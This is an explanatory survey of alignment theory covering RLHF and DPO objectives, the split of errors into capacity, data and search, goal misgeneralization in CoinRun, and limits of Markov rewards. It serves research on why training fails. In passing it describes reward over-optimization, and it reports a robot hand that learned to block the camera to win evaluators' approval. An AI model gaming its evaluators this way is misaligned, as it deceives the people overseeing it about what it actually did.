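# Impossibility Results About Objectives and Failures of Optimization in AI Alignment

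## Where can an alignment failure come from?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people want them to. Developers train a modern system by choosing a score, called the objective, and running an algorithm that adjusts a neural network to raise that score. The resulting system can behave badly because the objective rewards the wrong behaviour, or because training failed to meet a good objective. Training can fail in this way when there is too little data, the network is too small or the search stops too soon. More data and computing power help with this second problem, but they don't fix a wrong objective and can make its effects worse.

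Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have proved impossibility results about objectives. An impossibility result is a proof that no method in a stated class meets stated requirements under stated assumptions. Some concern what a score can express, some what can be learned from data about people, and some how to combine the wishes of people who disagree. Each proof applies only where its assumptions hold, though it is easy to quote one as if it applied more widely. To interpret a result correctly, a reader first needs to know which part of training it is about.

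### From an intention to a trained system

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives good answers. Let U be the true value of the chatbot's behaviour, meaning how good it is by the standard people actually care about. Nobody can write U down as a formula, so the company trains on a proxy, an objective that stands in for U. An objective is a loss or reward together with the distribution of cases over which training averages it. The company then collects a finite sample of cases and picks a model class, which is the set of functions that a network of a given design can compute. It then runs an optimizer, which changes the network's parameters in small steps that improve the score.

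The best-known version of this process for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps: collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, fit a reward model to those judgements, and optimize a policy against the reward model. A policy π gives the probability π(y | x) of each response y to each prompt x. A reward function r(x, y) scores responses, and a reward model is a trained network that estimates a reward function.

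People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so the judgements are usually comparisons. Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how choices depend on quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(η(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The sharpness η sets how strongly a difference in reward affects the choice. At η = 1, equal rewards give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers normally fix η at 1 and let the scale of the rewards do its work. They then choose r to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss, in which y_w is the answer that the person preferred and y_l the one that lost:

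L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

This loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding 100 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves it unchanged. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify reward differences but not reward levels.

The last step looks for a policy with high reward that stays near a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before this step:

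maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, penalizing this divergence keeps the policy to responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

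This problem has an exact solution, and their derivation is short. For each prompt, define a policy

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy π has no influence on Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt. So the optimum is π ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β). An answer that scores one point higher gains a factor of e^(1/β) in relative probability. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

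The same algebra yields direct preference optimization (DPO). The constant Z cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another, so developers can minimize the Bradley–Terry loss over policies directly and skip the reward model. With unlimited data, an unrestricted model class and an exact search, both routes end at the same policy, provided π_ref gives every answer some probability. A flaw in the comparison objective therefore affects both. (Notation varies. In the survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, β is the inverse of the β here, so a large value there means a weak penalty.)

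### Shortfalls of capacity, data and search

*The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) divides the gap between a trained model's score and the best possible score into three parts. All three are measured in expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution, not just the sample.

| Error | Expected loss of | minus expected loss of |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation (capacity) | the best function in the model class | the best function of any kind |
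| Estimation (data) | the function in the class that fits the sample best | the best function in the class |
| Optimization (search) | the function that the optimizer returns | the function in the class that fits the sample best |

A larger model class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error. Optimizing less precisely takes less computing time, and when time is the scarce resource, it can be better to use the time saved to process more examples. In Bottou and Bousquet's comparison, stochastic gradient methods performed best on new cases even though they were the worst at minimizing the training loss.

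Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the split to general-purpose AI. Their "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" is the belief that training produces a model that optimizes its objective. The belief would be correct under ideal conditions, meaning unlimited data from the training distribution, an unrestricted model class and an exactly found optimum. Maier and colleagues are right that real training never meets these conditions. They also state that none of the three errors can be negative, but the optimization error can be. A search that stops early can return a function that fits the sample less closely but the wider distribution better, so one shortfall can offset another even when measured by the objective.

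### The gap that remains under ideal conditions

None of these errors involves U. An objective-level failure is one that remains under ideal conditions, when all three errors are zero. Halpern and colleagues use this idealization to isolate how a comparison loss handles disagreement. They assume that the preference probabilities for every pair of answers are known and let each answer take any reward, so anything wrong with the result comes from the objective.

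Let π_U be the policy with the highest true value, π_r the exact optimum of the proxy, and π_t the policy that training returns. The regret of π_t, meaning the value lost by following it instead of π_U, is

U(π_U) − U(π_t) = [U(π_U) − U(π_r)] + [U(π_r) − U(π_t)]

The difference U(π_U) − U(π_r) is the part of the failure that comes from the objective, and it is never negative. The rest, U(π_r) − U(π_t), comes from capacity, data and search, and it can be positive or negative. An example with three possible responses to a prompt is enough to show this.

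| Response | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 9 |

An exact optimizer always gives C, which has a true value of 0 and a regret of 10. A policy that picks uniformly at random averages 7 on the proxy, two points below the optimum, and 5.33 in true value. Its regret is 4.67, because the objective adds 10 points and optimizing badly removes 5.33. A network too small to produce C would settle on B, which also scores 7 on the proxy but has a true value of 6. These two policies have the same shortfall on the proxy but different true values, so true value cannot be calculated from the shortfall. This is a small example of over-optimization, in which pushing a proxy higher lowers the true value.

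*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a proof that if proxy and true value differ by at most ε for every available policy, optimizing the proxy loses at most 2ε of true value. The true value of π_U is at most its proxy score plus ε. That score is no higher than the proxy score of π_r, which exceeds the true value of π_r by at most ε. Here the largest difference is 9, at C, so the bound is 18, which is uninformative because true values run from 0 to 10. The bound also requires the error to be small for every available policy. A small error on the answers people tested is not enough, because the optimizer may choose answers that nobody tested.

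### More data and different data

The distribution of cases is part of the objective, so the advice to "get more data" is ambiguous. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a cow detector that learns from photographs of cows in grassy fields. It may learn to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Another million photographs of the same fields would reduce the estimation error, but the data would still include no sand. Adding photographs from a beach would change the distribution and therefore the objective.

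The other example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Many people roll slowly through stop signs, so a perfect imitator does too, which is an objective-level failure.

An imitation objective can have the right optimum but give rare hazards so little weight that small shortfalls from the optimum are dangerous. Suppose that human drivers always steer round an obstacle, and that a model is equally likely to steer round it or hit it. The imitation loss on that case is log 2, about 0.69. If one case in 100,000 contains an obstacle, the average loss rises by only 0.000007, and a slightly better fit on wide empty roads more than offsets that. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that such a failure can persist with no estimation or optimization error. If the model class were also unrestricted, the failure would disappear, because an exact imitator copies the human response to every case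 that has any weight.

The cow on sand differs from both because it has no weight in training. Even ideal conditions therefore do not determine the detector's answer, and the objective allows the failure but does not require it. Goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, can begin when training leaves behavior undetermined in this way. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training on many separate requirements and testing on held-out ones.

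### Outer and inner alignment

Much of the alignment literature instead uses the terms outer and inner alignment, as defined by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend. That gap is close to the objective-level gap. Inner alignment applies when a trained network itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. It means closing the gap between that internal objective and the training objective.

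Inner misalignment in this sense can occur even when all three errors are zero. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn identical scores there, so all three errors can be zero for both. Maier and colleagues, however, use "inner misalignment" for the combined effect of the three errors. The terms have since changed further. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay of November 2025, Hubinger describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer, and inner alignment as ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. Because usage varies, ideal conditions are a safer test than these terms when reading a theorem.

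### Three strengths of claim

"The objective is wrong" can mean that a particular objective is wrong, that a particular method produces wrong objectives, or that no method in some class can produce a right one. An example from Casper and colleagues can be extended to illustrate all three. Evaluators always recognize that answers of type A are worth 1. They recognize that answers of type B are worth 10 only 40% of the time, and otherwise overlook their merits and judge them worth 0. If these judgments are taken at face value, B is worth 4 on average.

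An alignment failure can come from a single objective, from the method that produced it, or from the information the method uses. Suppose answer B is worth 10 when evaluators recognize it, which happens in 40% of comparisons, and 0 otherwise. B averages 4, which makes it better than answer A, but A wins the other 60% of comparisons. A reward model that ranks A above B is wrong, but that alone doesn't show that other reward models will be. A Bradley–Terry fit, however, puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 points, however many comparisons people supply, so the method itself yields the wrong ranking. If B were worth only 1.5 when recognized, it would average 0.6 and A would be the better answer, but the win rates would be the same. No method that uses only win rates can choose correctly in both cases, which is a simple example of an impossibility result.

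Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into tractable ones and fundamental ones, which can't be overcome without replacing RLHF with another method. These claims about the method rest on judgement rather than proof, and they call the distinction soft. It also doesn't match the distinction between objective-level failures and other failures. They class the tradeoff between the cost and the quality of feedback as fundamental, although an unlimited budget would remove it. Evaluators' partial view of what a system does is on their tractable list, but more feedback of the same kind wouldn't fix it. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object. Further judgements from the same images would have rewarded the same behaviour, however many were collected. Fixing the problem takes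 different data, which developers can often get.

### Changing the assumptions

We can find out how much an impossibility result establishes by changing one assumption at a time and checking what still holds. Seven changes matter most for results about objectives. We can examine most of them using the case in which B can be worth 10 and the case in which it can be worth 1.5.

- From the worst case to the typical case. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe a railway junction with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. A proxy that agrees on three settings and gives the crash 1.0 leads an unlimited optimizer straight to the crash. Their theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, not that it is common. If chance picks both the setting to misjudge and its new score between 0 and 1, the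 crash comes out on top one time in 40.
- From exact to approximate success. Always choosing B secures at least 60% of the best achievable average in both cases. Always choosing A secures only 25%.
- From deterministic to randomized choice. Choosing B about 65% of the time raises the guarantee to about 74%.
- From arbitrary to structured preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model holds with average value as the reward, the answer that wins more often is the better one. The impossibility disappears, because the assumption excludes the case in which B can be worth 10.
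- From poorer to richer feedback. Numerical ratings would tell the two cases apart. Casper and colleagues caution that people's ratings are often poorly calibrated and take more effort than comparisons.
- From unlimited to limited optimization. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, the fitted reward leads to A 60% of the time and B 40%. Compared with always choosing A, average value rises from 1 to 2.2 where B can be worth 10, and falls from 1 to 0.84 where it can be worth 1.5.
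- From no assumptions about people to some. If the zeros are oversights, B is really worth 10 every time in one case and 1.5 every time in the other. B is then the right choice in both, although it loses most of its comparisons. Whether the zeros are oversights is a fact about the evaluators, and win rates alone cannot settle it.

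## What can go wrong when the objective is right?

Even if the objective is right, meaning that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward behind those choices is the true value, the result can still be poor because of insufficient capacity, data or search. Greater scale removes only some of these shortfalls.

### Model classes that leave out the best policy

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of model capacity. It assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, so any shortfall comes from limits in the model classes. RLHF uses a class of reward models and a class of policies, while DPO uses only a class of policies. Each method is scored by the average true reward of its policy minus the KL penalty. How the methods compare depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward and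 whether the policy class contains the optimal policy.

| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both methods find the best policy | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| Reward class leaves it out | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF can do worse | The methods tie if the two classes match; otherwise either can win |

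Two classes "match" here if the reward class consists of exactly the functions β log(π/π_ref) that the policies can produce, ignoring constants.

One of their examples, with numbers added, covers both unequal cases. Responses A and B are worth 1 and response C is worth 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and β = 0.1. The best possible policy splits its answers between A and B and scores 0.96. Now suppose the network treats C as the midpoint between A and B, so the probability of C is always the geometric mean of the other two. If A and B are equally likely, C must be just as likely.

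RLHF does fairly well under this restriction. Its reward model rates C as worthless, so the best available policy almost always gives A (or almost always B) and gives C about once in 22,000 answers. It scores 0.89, and its only loss is the penalty for moving further from the reference policy. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons, in which A and B tie. In this class, making A more likely relative to C makes B less likely relative to C by the same factor, so the DPO loss is lowest when all three responses are equally likely. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy and scores 0.67.

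If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, DPO does better than RLHF. C's reward must then be the average of A's and B's. The best fit gives all three the same reward, so RLHF stays at 0.67, while DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches 0.96.

Which restriction is more likely in practice? A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its probabilities for the first token must already reflect the value of every possible continuation, weighted by how often the reference policy would write it. A reward model only has to score the finished answer. Shi and colleagues argue from this that a policy of a given size is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, which would explain why developers can often get away with small reward models. They tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters. Freezing the first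 half of the policy's layers put RLHF ahead, and freezing most of the reward model put DPO ahead. (They used online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's own outputs as training goes on.)

Scale removes this kind of failure once both classes are large enough to contain the truth, but enlarging only one may not help the method a developer uses.

### Why DPO becomes a misspecified estimator

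Statisticians call an estimation problem misspecified if the model class does not contain the truth. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO with a restricted policy class is a problem of this kind. Every policy has an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), and each implicit reward implies a win probability for every pair of responses. With unlimited data, DPO picks the policy that minimizes

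Σ n(y, y′)·KL(true win probability ‖ implied win probability)

where the sum runs over pairs and n(y, y′) is the share of comparisons spent on each pair. If some policy reproduces every win probability, every term is zero and the shares do not matter. If none does, DPO has to accept errors somewhere, and the shares decide where.

Their example has three responses, F, G and H, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0, the reference policy, all three are equally likely. Any change that makes F more likely than H makes G less likely than H. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large β, but the effect already appears at β = 1:

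| Policy | Probability of G, the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between F and H | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between F and G | 51% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 66% | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO raises θ to 1 to match F's one-point lead over H. The best response becomes the least likely one, and the average reward falls below where it started. The calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons, so adding more in the same proportions would change nothing. Different proportions or a richer policy class would help, and with an unrestricted class the proportions would not matter.

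Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response y, so that the fit can reproduce rewards that no policy in the class can express. Without a constraint, these numbers could fit the preference data on their own and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires the average of δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) over the reference policy to be zero, so δ does not affect the direction in which RLHF would first move the policy.

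In the example, δ must be the same for F and G. Setting δ to 2.5 for those two and 1 for H, with θ = −0.5, reproduces the rewards 2, 3 and 1 exactly. AuxDPO reaches this solution whatever the proportions of the comparisons, as long as they link all three responses. The resulting policy gives G 51% of the time, an improvement on the reference policy but less than RLHF's 66%. The requirement on δ is a local approximation, so it matches RLHF closely only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

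For real models, AuxDPO uses one auxiliary number per response in the dataset and replaces the exact requirement with a penalty. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%.

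### Too few comparisons

DPO can also need more data than reward learning when both model classes contain the truth. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token answers whose reward depends on only k of d features. They measure the average squared error in the reward differences between compared answers. Once the number of comparisons n reaches about d², this error is at least of order d/n for DPO. A reward model restricted to the best k features reduces it to order (k log d)/n.

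With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and a million comparisons, the DPO error is 0.001 and the reward-learning error is 0.00007, ignoring constants. DPO would need more than 14 million comparisons to reach the lower error. The difference again comes from the value of continuations. A policy's first token depends on everything that could follow it, so a reward that uses 10 features becomes a target that uses all 1,000.

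The advantage is less impressive for two reasons. First, Shi and colleagues cite a finding that a good reward model may need 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, or 42 to 75 out of 1,000. The advantage would then shrink from a factor of 14 to between 2 and 3.5. Second, the method has to search about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. For a method that runs in reasonable time, Shi and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(k·log d/n), which here is 0.008. That guarantee is weaker than DPO's 0.001 and stays weaker for every n that the DPO bound covers, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for a method that may be too slow to use.

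Their experiments suggest that practical reward learning still has some advantage. On datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward learning outperformed DPO as the data became scarcer. All of these errors shrink towards zero as the number of comparisons grows, so enough data does remove this failure.

### Data that fit two goals

More data of the same kind does not help if the data fits two goals equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

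Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers distinguish this goal misgeneralization from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

The share of coins collected can make such an agent look better than it is. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) measured an agent that ignored the coin but still picked it up 55.5% of the time, because the coin was often in its way. An agent with standard training picked up the coin only 3.63 percentage points more often, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

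The training levels were compatible with at least three goals: reach the coin, reach the wall, and keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the last two by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 trials. But the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest value to the position just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin.

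Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped navigating by location.

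This failure could be blamed on the data, the objective or the learning algorithm. Training on different levels fixes it, which suggests a data failure, but it can happen even when the estimation error is zero. On the original levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" give every policy the same score, so a billion more such levels, a larger network or an exact search would not favour either goal. The objective could be blamed because the distribution of levels is part of it. Langosco and colleagues would disagree, because they think the reward was perfectly specified, and they point out that the agent scores badly on that reward once the coin moves. The learning algorithm could be blamed because a different one might have picked the coin from the same levels.

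The split of regret into an objective part and a training part assumes that the objective has a single optimum π_r. Here the objective has several optima, and their true values differ once the coin moves, so the split does not settle whether the objective or the training is at fault. (Inferring a reward from behaviour leads to the same kind of tie.) Under either label, scale alone does not fix the failure, but training on levels that separate the goals can.

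### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

An optimizer can fail even with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to reward variance, which is how much the reward differs among responses the current policy is likely to give.

The reason is visible in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy. Suppose that each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and that the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The effect of y's logit on the average reward is then

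π(y)·(r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. This is small if y is rare or if its reward is close to the average. Squaring and adding these terms shows that the length of the whole gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward. A reward model can rank everything correctly and still put nearly all the separation among responses that the policy hardly ever gives. Training then has almost nothing to follow.

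Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance keeps the gradient small for some time after training starts. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times lower makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with an almost wholly inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model only has to give one good response a much higher reward than everything else. Because variance also depends on the policy, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor one for another.

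Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. Five trained reward models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly and had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's values closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are based on only a handful of reward functions, including the one built to demonstrate the effect.

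The squeezed reward is not a pure case of optimizer failure either, because even an exact optimizer would stay close to the reference policy. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, a lead of 0.01 points raises a response's relative probability by a factor of only 1.1. A cleaner case is the run trained directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. For the first couple of passes, training on some of the inaccurate reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

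More optimization eventually overcomes a flat reward, but developers usually stop after a few passes. Changing the search method can also help. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the ranking of the responses matters in this method, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, however little its rewards vary.

### When preferred responses become less likely

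The DPO loss depends on how much more likely the preferred response has become relative to the rejected one. It can therefore fall while both become less likely, if the rejected response's likelihood falls more. This effect is called likelihood displacement. Gopalan and colleagues describe work by Razin, Malladi and others (2024) that traced it to individual gradient steps.

In a made-up example, a policy starts with three equally likely responses, and one shared parameter controls their logits. Raising the parameter by 1 adds 1 to the logit of the preferred response, 0 to that of the rejected response and 3 to that of a third response, which isn't in any comparison. The preferred response is now 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But the probability of the preferred response has dropped from 33% to 11%, and that of the third response has risen to 84%.

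This cannot happen on a single comparison if every response has its own logit, because the step then raises one logit, lowers the other and doesn't change the rest. The best response also cannot lose probability at the exact optimum under ideal conditions. Its optimal probability is the reference probability times exp(r/β)/Z, and Z is an average of exp(r/β) over all responses, so the factor for the highest reward is at least 1. Comparisons that include the third response would reveal the error in the example.

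They would not always be enough. With F, G and H, the best response loses probability and a worse one gains it even when the data cover all three pairs and the search is exact, so no change of optimizer would prevent it. Gopalan and colleagues regard this as more extreme than likelihood displacement, in which the gap between the two responses at least shifts in favor of the better one.

### Training on the costs that people state

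It seems safe to assume that if people can state their objective correctly, a system should train on it. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested this assumption with chest X-rays. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Engineers commonly build such a ratio into training by multiplying the loss on pneumonia images by 99. The alternative is to train without weights, so that the network learns plain probabilities, and to apply the ratio afterwards. A network that gives pneumonia a probability of q would then report

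99q / (99q + 1 − q)

which turns a 2% chance of pneumonia into a score of 67%.

Autor and colleagues used 91,324 X-rays, each with a single label. They trained a standard image network five times with the weights and five times without them, applying the weights afterwards. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which the first method trains on. The average loss on test images was 0.805 for the first method and 0.749, about 7% lower, for the second. The second method did better in every run and after every pass through the data. It also did better on average in their other tests, by between 1.4% for another lung condition and 27% for cats in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The improvement in final decisions was smaller. A measure of how well the classifications served the stated objective rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and did not change for two of the other three conditions.

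Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn both what an image shows and what to report, and that the weights help with the second but hinder the first. Under the 99-to-1 ratio, the best report for an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for one with a 50% chance it is 99%. Learning to tell those two images apart barely changes the report, so over most of the range of probabilities, learning such differences does little to improve the training objective.

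Noise may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Pneumonia makes up about 0.3% of the training images, roughly 200, but the weights give those images about 23% of the total influence. Estimates that depend so heavily on a small sample are noisy. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical argument because unweighted predictions without adjustment did worse than weighted training. That comparison does not rule out noise, because unadjusted probabilities do not account for the 99-to-1 ratio and would score badly on the weighted loss however precise they were.

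Under ideal conditions the two methods would produce identical predictions, so the weighted loss is also a right objective, but it is harder to learn from. Applying the costs afterwards also lets a hospital with a different ratio use the same network without retraining. This approach requires a model that reports probabilities for a fixed list of classes, and Autor and colleagues leave systems that act over many steps to later work.

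## What can a reward function express, and what can data reveal about it?

The examples so far have mostly involved a single decision, such as choosing an answer or classifying an X-ray. A robot or a software agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. In each state s the agent picks an action a, and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chances of each next state s′. The agent earns a reward r(s, a) at every step, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return:

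E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step.

Some behaviours do not result from exactly optimizing any reward function, so a developer who wants them has no reward function to write. Many different reward functions also lead to the same behaviour, so someone who infers a reward function by watching an expert cannot tell which one is right. Both limits hold even under ideal conditions.

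### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Suppose a robot makes deliveries to a north site and a south site in turn, and each time it can bring goods from supplier A or supplier B. Its owner wants the two sites to have different suppliers but doesn't mind which site gets which. If AB is the policy that brings A's goods to the north site and B's to the south, then AB and BA are acceptable, and AA and BB are not.

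No Markov reward ranks both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. The return of a policy is a contribution from the north plus a contribution from the south, and each contribution depends only on the supplier used there. Therefore

return(AB) + return(BA) = return(AA) + return(BB)

because each side contains the same four contributions. If AB and BA both beat AA and BB, the left side would have to be larger.

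This is a version of an example by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward function can express. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

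The result depends on what the owner asks for. If AA were acceptable too, no reward could make AA, AB and BA equally good and BB worse, but a lower reward for using supplier B would rank all three above BB. If the owner is happy to get AB specifically, a reward of 1 for using A in the north and 1 for using B in the south makes AB optimal. An exact optimizer would then do what the owner wants, but an inexact one might not, because under this reward AA earns about half as much as AB, while BA, which the owner likes as much as AB, earns nothing.

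Adding a little history to the state removes the problem. Suppose the state includes the supplier of the last delivery, and the reward is 1 whenever the new supplier is different and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.9, AB and BA each have a return of 9, while AA and BB each have a return of 0. The equation above no longer applies, because the robot's reward at one site now depends on what it did at the other.

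Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this repair extends. They start from preferences between gambles over histories and assume the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: any two gambles are comparable.
- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change which is better.
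- Continuity: an option that ranks between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between them.

Under these axioms, some utility function u gives the value of every history, and a gamble is as good as its average utility. If the reward at each step is the change in u, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. So a reward function can express every goal that satisfies the axioms, as long as the reward can depend on history.

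A Markov reward needs one more axiom. Adding the same first step to the start of two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a discount between 0 and 1, which may vary with the step. The delivery task violates this axiom because changing the first step reverses the preference, which no positive discount can do. After A in the north, B is the better choice in the south, but after B in the north, A is better.

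Remembering the last supplier only doubles the number of states, but remembering everything is rarely practical, because twenty choices between two actions have more than a million possible histories. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm to check whether the extra memory is necessary. For a known, finite environment, it either finds a Markov reward for the task or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and sets of very dissimilar policies were the least likely to have one.

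This limit mostly does not apply to chatbots. A language model's state is all the text so far, so a reward for its answer can depend on everything earlier in the conversation.

### Goals that a longer memory does not rescue

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three classes of task that people often want done: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, and keeping options open. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies as the task does, because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They prove that in each class, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks. Letting the reward depend on history helps with only some of these tasks.

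Suppose an agent can help one of two groups of patients at each step. If it always helps the first group, the groups' expected benefits are 10 and 0. If it always helps the second, they are 0 and 10, and if it tosses a coin at each step, they are 5 and 5. If the goal is to maximize the smaller expected benefit, tossing the coin is the best of the three policies. But under any single Markov reward, its return is halfway between those of the other two, so it cannot beat both.

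Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express a multi-objective task only if the task amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out giving one objective strict priority, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximizing one objective subject to a minimum on another. In the patient example, letting the reward depend on history solves only part of the problem. A history-based reward can favour tossing a coin at each step over always helping the same group, because the agent then usually helps both groups. It cannot do the same for a policy that tosses a coin once and then helps the chosen group throughout. The expected benefits are again 5 and 5, so the goal ranks this policy above always helping the first group and above always helping the second. But the policy leads to one of the same two histories with equal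 chances, so its value under any history-based reward is halfway between theirs. Preferring a gamble to both of its equally good outcomes violates the independence axiom. A history-based reward can serve the related goal of making the smaller of the two actual totals as large as possible on average.

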